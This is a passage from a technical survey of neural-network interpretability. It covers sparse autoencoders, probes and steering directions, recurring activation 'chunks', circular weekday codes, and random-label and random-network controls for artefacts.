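Each row of the encoder W_enc is a direction that reads one feature. Each column of the decoder W_dec is the direction that the feature adds back. The function σ sets weak activations to zero: the simplest version, ReLU, removes negative numbers, while TopK keeps only the K largest. Training minimises

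$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstructions. The right-hand term penalises the total activation, which favours reconstructing each vector from a few features. With a larger λ, the autoencoder uses fewer features but reconstructs the vectors less accurately.

An autoencoder for the two-unit layer above could use the cup, ball and key directions in both its encoder and its decoder. Given the vector for a cup, it would produce the activations (1, 0, 0) and rebuild the vector exactly. Given the vector for a cup and a ball together, it would produce (0.5, 0.5, 0). The nonzero activations match the right objects, but the rebuilt vector is half the length of the original.

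### Reading a concept and writing it

The direction that best detects a concept often differs from the direction the network adds when the concept is present. Suppose that a cup adds (1, 0) to the activity and bright light adds (1, 1). Projecting the activity on (1, 0), the direction a cup adds, gives 1 both for a cup in the dark and for an empty table in bright light.

The solution is to read along a direction that is perpendicular to what the light adds, which here is (1, −1).

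| Scene | Activation vector | Read with (1, 0) | Read with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, dim light | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Empty table, bright light | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Cup, bright light | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Steering should use the direction that writes the concept into the vector. Adding (1, −1) to the vector for a dim, empty table is equivalent to adding two cups and removing one dose of light, so it also changes the brightness.

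Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that the two directions answer different questions. The reading direction can show where in a picture the concept appears. The writing direction can show how the network's prediction responds to it. If you have a good reader, you can estimate the writer from how the activation vector x varies with the reader's output z:

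$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{cov}(x, z)}{\text{var}(z)}$$

If you replace z with a label that is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, this formula gives exactly the difference of means. So the difference of means estimates how the activations change when the concept is present, as long as nothing else differs between the two groups. For that reason, it may work poorly for detecting the concept from the activations.

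### Changing the direction and watching the output

In a well-known 2024 demonstration, Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its activation, the model's answers focused more on the bridge. They also reported features for deception, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and security vulnerabilities in code.

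Lee and colleagues describe further tests from 2025. Agarwal and colleagues tried linear probes and steering on six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, and found that both methods worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Kim and colleagues found that steering a model's political perspective also worked best in the middle layers. These results are a little awkward for the theory, because the mathematical arguments that training leads models to represent concepts as directions apply only to the last layer, just before the model computes its output. Nobody has a settled explanation of why the middle layers do better.

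Most of this evidence comes from networks trained to produce labels or words. Their last step compares the activation vector with one direction per label or word, so training itself could push concepts onto directions. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) tested a network that lacks this step (a "classification head") and recognises individual western lowland gorillas in camera-trap pictures. They started with DINOv3, an image transformer trained on unlabelled photographs, and trained it further to give similar vectors to pictures of the same gorilla and dissimilar vectors to pictures of different gorillas.

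Neither training stage used the words "male" or "female", but a linear probe could read a gorilla's sex from the network's activity. On gorillas the network had never seen, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91, meaning a random picture of a male had a 91% chance of scoring as more male than a random picture of a female. For age (adult or not), the AUROC was 0.89. DINOv3 separated the sexes about equally well before the gorilla training, so the concept did not come from that training.

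To test whether the network uses the direction, Nolting and colleagues added it to the activity for one picture and looked up the five most similar pictures of *other* gorillas. At a moderate strength, 24% of pictures switched from a match of the same sex to one of the opposite sex, compared with under 4% for random directions. Fewer than 1% of the steered vectors fell outside the normal range, so the intervention had not simply broken the network. Steering by age had a substantial effect only at strengths that also pushed many vectors out of that range.

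The test set included only 21 gorillas of known sex, and the probe may partly rely on a shortcut, since it often used the infant in pictures of nursing mothers. But a shortcut alone would hardly explain how the probe placed blackbacks, maturing males that can be hard to distinguish from adult females. Although it learned from two labels, it placed most blackbacks between the females and the fully mature silverbacks.

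The difference of means reached only 0.77 for sex, but it could still be the right direction, because it estimates how the network writes sex into its activations, while the test measured how well a direction reads sex from them. The researchers steered with the probe's direction, which is fitted for reading. A good writing direction might have changed more matches, or changed them with weaker steering.

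### Representational atoms

None of this shows that a layer's activity as a whole breaks down into concept directions. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how close a set of candidate directions comes to providing such a breakdown.

**Fidelity** measures how well the candidates rebuild the activation vectors, as the share of the vectors' variation that the reconstruction captures (R²).

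**Stability** measures whether the candidates can be told apart when the network adds several together. Suppose that every vector is a sum of at most K directions of length 1, and let μ (the coherence) be the largest overlap between any two of them, ignoring its sign. Each vector then has only one possible breakdown into K or fewer directions if

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

To see why, suppose the same vector had two different breakdowns. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2K directions that adds up to zero, so the other directions must cancel the one with the largest weight. There are at most 2K − 1 others, and each overlaps with that direction by at most μ and has no larger a weight, so they cannot cancel it if (2K − 1)μ is less than 1.

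In the toy layer, the overlap μ is 0.5. This satisfies the bound for K = 1 but not for K = 2, which requires an overlap below 0.33. Two objects can be ambiguous in this layer because a cup plus a ball gives the same vector as *minus* one key. For K = 50, the overlap must be below 1/99, or about 0.010.

Few real dictionaries satisfy this for every pair of directions and every input, so Hu and colleagues report the largest percentage at which the bound holds. At 90%, for example, they use the overlap that 90% of pairs do not exceed and the number of active directions that 90% of inputs do not exceed. They also measure overlap with an inner product fitted to the dictionary instead of ordinary angles. Stretching a layer and undoing the stretch in the next layer would change ordinary angles without changing the network's behaviour.

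"Stability" in this sense differs from agreement between training runs. Two autoencoders with different random starting points could both score 99% and have no directions in common.

By these measures, single neurons have high fidelity, because they lose no information, but low stability. The table shows averages over six layers of Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text. Gemma Scope is a published collection of sparse autoencoders, and Hu and colleagues trained the other four.

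| Directions | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 features | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma Scope, 65,000 features | 76% | 67% |
| New, ReLU | 75% | 86% |
| New, TopK with K = 50 | 89% | 39% |
| New, JumpReLU | 95% | 98% |
| New, BiJumpReLU | 97% | 99.8% |

JumpReLU keeps an activation only if it exceeds a learned threshold. BiJumpReLU, the paper's own design, adds a negative threshold, so a feature can be active in either direction. BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and data, and the models included two image generators.

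The stability score depends heavily on how many features are active. With K, the number of active features, fixed at 50, the score is the share of pairs whose overlap is below 0.010. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions would score about 37%, so the TopK autoencoder's 39% gives almost no information about the directions it learned. When the researchers reduced K to 20, its score rose to 85%.

High scores on both measures can also come from memorisation. The new autoencoders had about 221,000 features, and the researchers collected 300,000 activation vectors per layer. If an autoencoder had one feature for each vector, K would be 1 and both scores would be perfect, but the features would not stand for anything that different inputs share. The researchers found that more stable autoencoders tended to have features with more consistent meanings (a rank correlation of 0.71), which suggests that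 the features are not just memorised inputs, although a feature that is active for only one input also gets a perfect score on their measure of consistency.

The proof that threshold autoencoders recover the atoms also has a gap. It assumes that every atom has length 1 under the paper's inner product, but with 221,000 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the stated formula gives an average squared length of about 0.01. This doesn't affect the bound on μ, which holds for any set of directions of length 1.

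Hu and colleagues then compared the atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts describe the meanings of words with about 2,500 basic components, such as "bacteria" or "district". Only about 1% of the components they tested matched a single atom. In Gemma-2-2B, the best single atom for a component covered 23% of its words and phrases on average, while a combination of 62 atoms covered 99%. Precision was 69% in both cases.

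Some of the combinations are convincing. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, 28 atoms picked out 1,050 of the 1,076 entries for "district" with no false positives. Two atoms recovered all eight entries for "Malawi" and added "Kwacha", the country's currency, which the experts had missed. Others look more like collections of unrelated entries. The 109 atoms for "bacteria" in Gemma-2-2B, for example, also cover "game theory" and "announcer". Memorisation is an even greater concern here because the autoencoder had about 147,000 features per layer for 123,000 words and phrases, although the researchers counted only atoms that were active for at least two entries.

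### Faults of learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder can distort the network's directions even if the linear representation hypothesis is true. Barez and colleagues list known failures, including dead features, feature splitting and feature absorption.

Features that never activate are called dead. In the Wikipedia test on Gemma-2-2B, the ReLU autoencoder used 24% of its features, the TopK autoencoder 16%, and the BiJumpReLU autoencoder 91%.

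**Feature splitting** happens when a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones, such as "poodle" and "terrier" in place of "dog". No dictionary size is obviously right. O'Mahony and colleagues faced the same choice when they set the distance allowed within a cluster. For an Inception V3 unit that was active for underwater pictures, they got either one underwater direction or separate directions for scuba divers and for scenes such as coral, depending on that distance.

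**Feature absorption** is worse for anyone who wants to name a feature, and the penalty on total activation encourages it. Suppose the network represents a dog by adding an "animal" direction and a perpendicular "dog" direction, each of length 1. An autoencoder with these two features has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 (times λ) for every dog. If its dog feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can rebuild the same vector with one activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the merged feature gives a lower loss. The "animal" feature then stays off for dogs but still responds to cats and horses, and someone who names it "animal" will be wrong about dogs without any warning.

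The penalty also makes activations too small. If a feature's true strength is s, the activation a that minimises (s − a)² + λa is s − λ/2. TopK autoencoders avoid this by fixing the number of active features instead of using the penalty. This limit still encourages merging "animal" with "dog", because merging them leaves room for another feature.

Hu and colleagues reply that people's concepts are combinations of finer atoms, so a dictionary that splits "dog" into breeds has not failed. This view may also explain why steering a single feature often has incomplete effects or side effects. In defending the dictionary, however, they give up the simpler claim that each human concept has its own direction.

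Researchers can also find directions without a dictionary. The Othello and gorilla experiments used only probes, so the faults of autoencoders don't weaken their results, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* notes growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple linear methods. But a probe can find only a concept that a researcher thought to label. For example, the researchers who probed the Othello model for black and white pieces nearly missed a direction that was there.

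## The case that concepts are recurring patterns in groups of units

A concept can be coded as a region of a layer's activity rather than a direction. In the third toy code, "cup" was the region where both units were near 2. Real networks may also represent concepts this way, with a group of units returning to the same region whenever the same concept comes up.

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* that training should produce such regions. Text is full of repetition, and a network that predicts it well should respond to the repeated parts in similar ways. Their **reflection hypothesis** is that the activity of a well-trained network mirrors the regularities in its training data. They call a recurring pattern a **chunk**, after the psychological term for the pieces into which people divide what they see and hear.

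A chunk consists of a set of units C, the average activity m of those units, and a limit Δ on how far the activity may stray. An activation vector h belongs to the chunk if

$$\frac{\lVert h_C - m \rVert^2}{d} \le \Delta$$

where h_C is the part of the vector that covers the units in C, and d is the number of units in the whole layer. So a chunk is a ball around m. Units outside C can have any value, which means that a layer can hold two chunks at once if they use different units. In the toy code, a ball plus a cup made a key because all three objects used the same two units.

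### Finding chunks

Wu and colleagues' main method is population averaging, which needs labels. Suppose that a layer has four units and a short text contains the word "cheese" three times (the numbers are invented):

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "cheese" | 2.1 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second "cheese" | 1.9 | −0.9 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Third "cheese" | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
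| Average | 2.0 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

1. Keep the units that stay within some tolerance of their average every time. With a tolerance of 0.3, unit 2 drops out.
2. Set Δ to the largest deviation among the three examples. This comes from the second "cheese": (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1²)/4 = 0.015.
3. Test new vectors. For (2.1, −2.0, −1.1, 0.6), the deviation is 0.0075, so the method reports "cheese". For a "cake" vector of (1.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5), it is 0.37, so the method reports no cheese.

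The researchers repeat this with 40 tolerances, from 2 down to about 0.0003, and keep the one that works best on the training text.

Unit 4 is also at 0.5 for "cake". The method keeps it because its value is steady for "cheese", and the method doesn't require that value to differ for other words. Some units in a "cheese" chunk may therefore have nothing to do with cheese.

Discrete sequence chunking, a method for very small networks, needs no labels. It sorts each unit's values into numbered clusters, so the state of a 12-unit network becomes a string such as 221103343111. It then repeatedly merges strings that often follow one another, much as some file-compression programs do.

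Unsupervised chunk discovery is for large networks without labels. It learns a dictionary of vectors D_k by minimising

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_k \, \cos(D_k, x_j)$$

where the x_j are M activation vectors and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Only the best match counts, so each activation vector gets one dictionary entry, whereas a sparse autoencoder would add several together. The entries cover all the units and the cosine ignores length, so these "chunks" are really directions. They also leave a lot out. In layer 10 of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the typical cosine between a vector and its best match was around 0.5, which means that the match accounts for about a quarter of the vector's squared length.

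### Grafting a stored state

Wu and colleagues first tested the hypothesis on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, at each step. A network with 12 hidden units learned to predict the next letter in sequences where ABCD appeared among runs of E. After training, a lookup table from state strings to letters correctly identified every current letter in new sequences. In a sample of the table, A, B, C and D have one string each and E has a dozen, perhaps because the network needs several states to keep track of what came before.

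The researchers then replaced the network's hidden state with a stored one, a step they call **grafting**. When they grafted the state for A, B or C and supplied B, C or D as the next input, the network predicted C, D or E. This is weak evidence that the state matters, because the input alone determines the next letter in these sequences. For example, C always follows B.

A harder test used two identical networks that had learned the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN. Both then trained on sequences with a new word, ABCDLMN, which joins parts of two old ones. In the original sequences E came after ABCD, so the ordinary network had to unlearn that prediction and did badly at first. In the other network, whenever D arrived, the researchers grafted in the stored state for having just read J and replaced the input with K. This network then predicted L, as it would in the middle of JKLMN, and was more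 accurate on the new sequences than the ordinary network. Replacing only the input did not help, so the stored state contains something the network needs to continue the word.

But the researchers knew that L should follow D, and they chose when to make the graft and which state to insert. They therefore gave one network the right answer at the point where the other went wrong. The experiment shows that a learned state can function in a new word as it did in the old one if someone inserts it there. On its own, the ordinary network did not reuse what it had learned about JKLMN in this way.

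### Words in a language model

Wu and colleagues used population averaging to find chunks in Llama 3 for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake". The chunks detected their words with few misses and few false alarms at every layer, and the "cheesecake" chunk differed from the other two. However, they found the chunks in one passage and tested them on only one other. Both passages are about cheesecake and mention graham crackers and a "match made in heaven", so it's hard to tell whether the "cheese" chunk would also appear in text on another subject.

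The method also worked for the 100 most common English words in Llama 3 and three models with other designs. It did better on words with a specific meaning than on prepositions. Wu and colleagues suspect that the network has several patterns for a preposition, depending on context. If a unit has a value of 2 for "in January" and −2 for "in the box", its average is 0, which matches neither use.

Detecting the word that a model has just read is also easy, since the first layer gives each token a fixed vector and later layers add to it. Wu and colleagues ran a more demanding test, looking for a chunk shared by 20 stories in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. Among new stories, the chunk appeared only in those that followed this plot, at the ends of sentences. There were only 33 new stories, though, so the chunk might reflect the vocabulary typical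 of such stories rather than the plot.

Population averaging detected the three cheesecake words better than sparse autoencoder features did. But the test compared a pattern over many units with individual features, chosen because they were the most active for the word. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage, because a human concept usually corresponds to a combination of features. Population averaging also learned from labels, so a linear probe trained on the same passage would be a fairer comparison.

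Changing the activity of a chunk's units can change what Llama 3 writes. When researchers set the units of the "cheese" chunk to their average values at one token, the text that followed shifted towards cheese. When they "froze" a chunk by setting its units to zero, the corresponding word could be absent from the output even after prompts designed to elicit it. The freezing result is harder to interpret. If unit 4 is at 0.5 for every word, setting it to zero disturbs every word, so the experiment needs to be compared with freezing the same number of other units.

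### Regions and polytopes

A region is sometimes just a direction with a threshold. The squared distance between a vector h and the centre of a ball m is

$$\lVert h - m \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert m \rVert^2 - 2\, h \cdot m$$

where h · m is the weighted sum of h's entries with m's entries as the weights. If all activation vectors have the same length, only the last term varies, so being close to m is the same as having a large enough projection on it. Transformers rescale their activation vectors to roughly a standard length before each block reads them. For a ball that covers a whole layer, then, the two views nearly coincide.

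Rescaling would also make the patterns in the third toy code indistinguishable, because (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) all become (0.71, 0.71). A network could avoid this with an extra unit that is always 1, since (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) point in different directions. A chunk over only some of the units can still differ from a direction, because the length of that part of the vector can vary even after the whole vector is rescaled.

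Without rescaling, the next layer can read the toy code with two ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero. Let P = ReLU(A + B − 2) and Q = ReLU(A + B − 4), and let the cup score be P − 2Q:

| | A + B | P | Q | Cup score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Key | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Increasing A and B together raises the cup score when only P is on, but lowers it when both P and Q are on. Each combination of on and off units defines a region called a **polytope**, within which the network computes a single linear formula. On the polytope view, a direction has a dependable meaning only within a polytope or a group of similar neighbouring polytopes. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this view in which directions are valid where there are few polytope boundaries.

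There is some evidence that polytope boundaries in an image classifier follow meaning, because they are denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class, though the difference is small. A bigger problem is that polytopes are hard to use. With 300 ReLU units there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, too many to study individually, so researchers have to group them. A group that stands for "cat in the snow" gives no obvious way to get "cat" or "snow" separately, whereas directions make this easy.

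### Circles, spokes and spheres

The days of the week are the best-known case of a code that needs more than one direction. Engels and colleagues call a code irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent of each other or that are never active together. If latitude and longitude vary independently, a code for both is reducible because it is two separate codes. A code whose points form a circle is irreducible, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

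Engels and colleagues found circles using sparse autoencoders. The sparsity penalty discourages an autoencoder from covering a circle with two features that are active together, so it learns many features that point to different places on the circle. Neighbouring features have similar directions, and grouping them reveals the whole circle. The researchers found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, another language model.

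To test whether a model uses its circle of weekdays, the researchers asked it questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the point for Monday to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activity at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed Mistral's answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activity did. Mistral answers 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, while GPT-2, which also has a circle, answers only 8.

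The circle identifies the day or month, but the model doesn't have to do the addition on it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

It is also doubtful that the points between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" a little towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. The shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activity halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train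 by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activity steadily round the circle at an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states. This fits the idea that concepts are regions, though the researchers are not sure that low sensitivity to small changes is a reliable sign of a meaningful state.

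But each region stretches outwards from the centre of the circle like a spoke, rather than forming a ball. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" put the activity closer to the centre along one of the spokes. The angle seems to represent the day, and the distance from the centre how certain the day is.

The regions also move as the surrounding text changes. Across ordinary web text, the activity for any one day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. A fixed ball in this plane that contained most Mondays would therefore contain many Tuesdays too. Most of the scatter arose because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23. The recurring pattern is therefore the arrangement of the days relative to one another,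 which population averaging could miss because it is used to find units that return to the same values.

Weekdays are discrete, so colours and temperatures may be better concepts in which to look for continuous codes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), steering along curves for these concepts changed a model's answers smoothly. However, Gupta and colleagues found that steering along even the weekday circle produces fairly smooth changes when done close to the output, so such tests should also include steering at early layers.

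The shape of a code seems to depend on the concept. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, found circles, lines and clusters for different concepts of time, and the shapes were stable across model families. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a model decides where to break a line of text, found codes for numbers that curve in ripples through several dimensions. On a short straight line, 41 and 42 would be almost the same point. The ripples move them further apart without needing a separate dimension for every number.

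The most elaborate example so far is a spherical map of the night sky, which Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, recovered from the activity of most of the large open models they examined. The typical error for objects left out of the fitting was as low as 12° to 21°, about the width of one to two fists held at arm's length.

### How codes form during training

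Recurring patterns alone don't show that a network has learned anything, because an untrained network with random weights also tends to return to similar states when the same letters recur. Wu and colleagues compared trained and untrained recurrent networks on sequences with the words AB, ABCD and CDAB, in which CD comes before E in one word and before AB in another. Activity was more regular in the untrained networks, while the trained networks had more distinct states and more chunks. This suggests that training splits a pattern in two where the context changes what comes next. Some of the extra chunks may come from the clustering method, since there were more chunks than words in the sequences.

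*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how circles arise from the data. It starts from simple word-embedding models, which give each word a vector and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. In these models, h · m for two words' vectors closely approximates a score for how much more often than chance the words appear together.

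Suppose the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. These vectors give exactly those scores:

$$\text{winter} = (1, 0), \quad \text{spring} = (0, 1), \quad \text{summer} = (-1, 0), \quad \text{autumn} = (0, -1)$$

The four seasons lie on a circle, in order, though nobody told the model that they form a cycle. More generally, if the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the largest part of the vector for month x is

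$$a_1\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{12}\right)$$

plus smaller waves that go round two or more times a year. The predicted shapes closely match those in large language models, although the proof covers only word-embedding models.

Karkada and colleagues then removed from their Wikipedia statistics every case of two months appearing near each other. The months, excluding "May", still formed a circle in the right order. Other words are also associated with particular months. "Ski" tends to appear near "December" and "beach" near "August", and these associations are enough to reconstruct the order of the months. This result supports a more precise form of the reflection hypothesis than the ABCD experiments do, one that predicts which regularity in the text will produce which pattern.

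Following a concept through training is harder. Researchers can save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and train a sparse autoencoder on each. But *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that autoencoders with different random starting points learn partly different features, so a feature that seems to appear between two checkpoints may only reflect a difference between the autoencoders. That paper and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) therefore use a **crosscoder**, a single dictionary trained on all the checkpoints together. Each feature has one direction per checkpoint, and the length of the direction shows how strongly the feature contributes there. If the length is 0.1 early in training and 0.9 later, most of the feature developed in between.

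*Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead studies a version of CLIP whose own features are sparse enough to inspect directly. At 1% of training, after one pass through the data, the model already had features that responded to a concept in both pictures and words. Some features later changed to a completely different concept. This model's design forces its features to be sparse, so ordinary networks may develop differently. A crosscoder would probably record such a change as one feature fading and another growing, even if the same unit stood for both concepts in turn.

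## The case that the observer or the method supplies the concept

Researchers named most of the codes described so far by choosing some categories, or building a method that produces them, and then finding activity that matched. Sceptics argue that this kind of match shows only a correlation with the researcher's category, because many other categories would have matched the same activity. Training rewards accurate predictions, and a network can make them without dividing up the world as people do.

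Suppose that someone trains a probe for "basketball" on pictures in which the basketballs happen to be the only orange things. As Freiesleben points out, the resulting direction might stand for "orange" instead. New pictures can help to tell such categories apart:

| New picture | "Basketball" | "Orange" | "Orange and round" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball on a court | yes | yes | yes |
| Basketball in a black-and-white photograph | yes | no | no |
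| Traffic cone | no | yes | no |
| An orange (the fruit) | no | yes | yes |

If only the pictures of the basketball and the orange score high on the direction, "orange and round" and "orange with a dimpled surface" fit equally well, since basketballs and orange peel both have dimples. More pictures would rule out more categories, but any finite set leaves more than one category that fits every picture.

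### Choosing a concept by giving examples

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes between a concept's extension (all the things it applies to) and its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts (a cat has fur and four legs). He thinks there is evidence that networks learn such relations, for example between airplanes and hangars. But the methods for detecting concepts rely on a small sample of the extension, which does not determine the meaning.

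Network Dissection can only assign concepts from a fixed list. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best explanation on a list may be false because the true one may not be on it. People can inspect the pictures without a list, but the pictures may still fit more than one concept. Where people see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Concept activation vectors let the user supply any examples, but the examples can still share something the user didn't notice, such as the colour of the basketballs in them.

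Räz suggests using several methods with different weaknesses and trusting a concept more when they agree. This only helps if the methods fail independently, and two methods that use the same photographs could both lead researchers to mistake "orange" for "basketball". He also suggests using synthetic pictures in which researchers control the parts and textures. This seems better suited to the problem, because the pictures could include blue basketballs.

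Freiesleben argues that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. People routinely adapt a trained network to a new task with little extra data, which would hardly work if the network had learned only quirks of the original pictures. But an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda can make a classifier label it a gibbon, so the classifier must rely on some features that people don't use. People can't find those features with concept activation vectors, because they would have to supply examples of concepts they don't have.

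He is more sceptical that single units store human concepts. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane", and he expects that removing all of them would do little harm. That looks doubtful after the VGG-16 experiments, in which removing 20 units reduced accuracy on a scene almost to chance. He leaves open that a network could store concepts across many units.

### What would count as an artefact

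Researchers can't test every rival category, but they can replace part of the experiment with something random and see whether the result survives.

| What the researcher makes random | If the network learned the code | If the code is an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | The probe does much worse | The probe does about as well |
| The network's weights | The code disappears or becomes much simpler | The method finds equally good codes |
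| The autoencoder's starting point | The same directions return | Different directions take their place |

### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that read a word's part of speech from the language model ELMo. Its **control task** randomly assigns each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. The word keeps that tag in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the one assigned to each word.

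| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units memorises well enough that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo organises words. The gap between accuracy on real tags and accuracy on random tags can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes read the real tags slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was larger in the second, at 31.4 points. The first layer may have scored higher only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

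But a small gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random tags doesn't show that the real tags are absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a network's vectors may also contain the information needed for the random tags. If a vector identifies the word, a probe can look up the word's tag, whether real or random. The paper's own method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes tested, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

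A control also has to preserve the shortcut it is meant to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

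A control with random labels can't show whether the probe detects "basketball" or "orange". Shuffling the labels destroys both matches equally, so the probe would pass the control under either name.

### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had another language model describe each one. They then scored each description by how well it picked out the tokens that activate the feature.

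In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. They scored close to chance only in another control, which used a fresh random input vector for every occurrence of a token.

That control suggests an explanation. Even a random network gives each token the same input vector every time, so it carries information about which token it has read. Suppose that an input vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z says how strongly each is present. A random layer that multiplies the vector by a matrix W produces

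$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

Multiplying a sparse sum of the columns of D by a weight matrix W gives the same sparse sum with new directions, the columns of WD. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature in an untrained network that can be accurately described as responding to the word "cheese". The ReLU steps between layers complicate this argument, but Heap and colleagues found in toy models that random networks may even make their activity sparser.

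Features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as you would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues claim that average description scores can't show that autoencoders find more in trained networks, but they explicitly don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more there.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports measures that do separate trained networks from untrained ones. It looks for small groups of a transformer's own units that respond to related words. In 200 attempts on each untrained network, it found no such group in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and one group in Mistral 7B that responded to words including "widely", "itched" and "installed". Its scores for detecting concepts averaged 0.60 to 0.68 in the untrained networks and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained ones.

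*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared autoencoders trained by the same recipe on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and on a random copy of it. A measure of unevenness in the geometry of the autoencoders' dictionaries was higher for the trained model in all ten layers and stayed near its minimum for the random copy. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it shows that fitting an autoencoder doesn't create the unevenness by itself.

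### Different starting points

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M. They trained both on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the reading and the writing directions.

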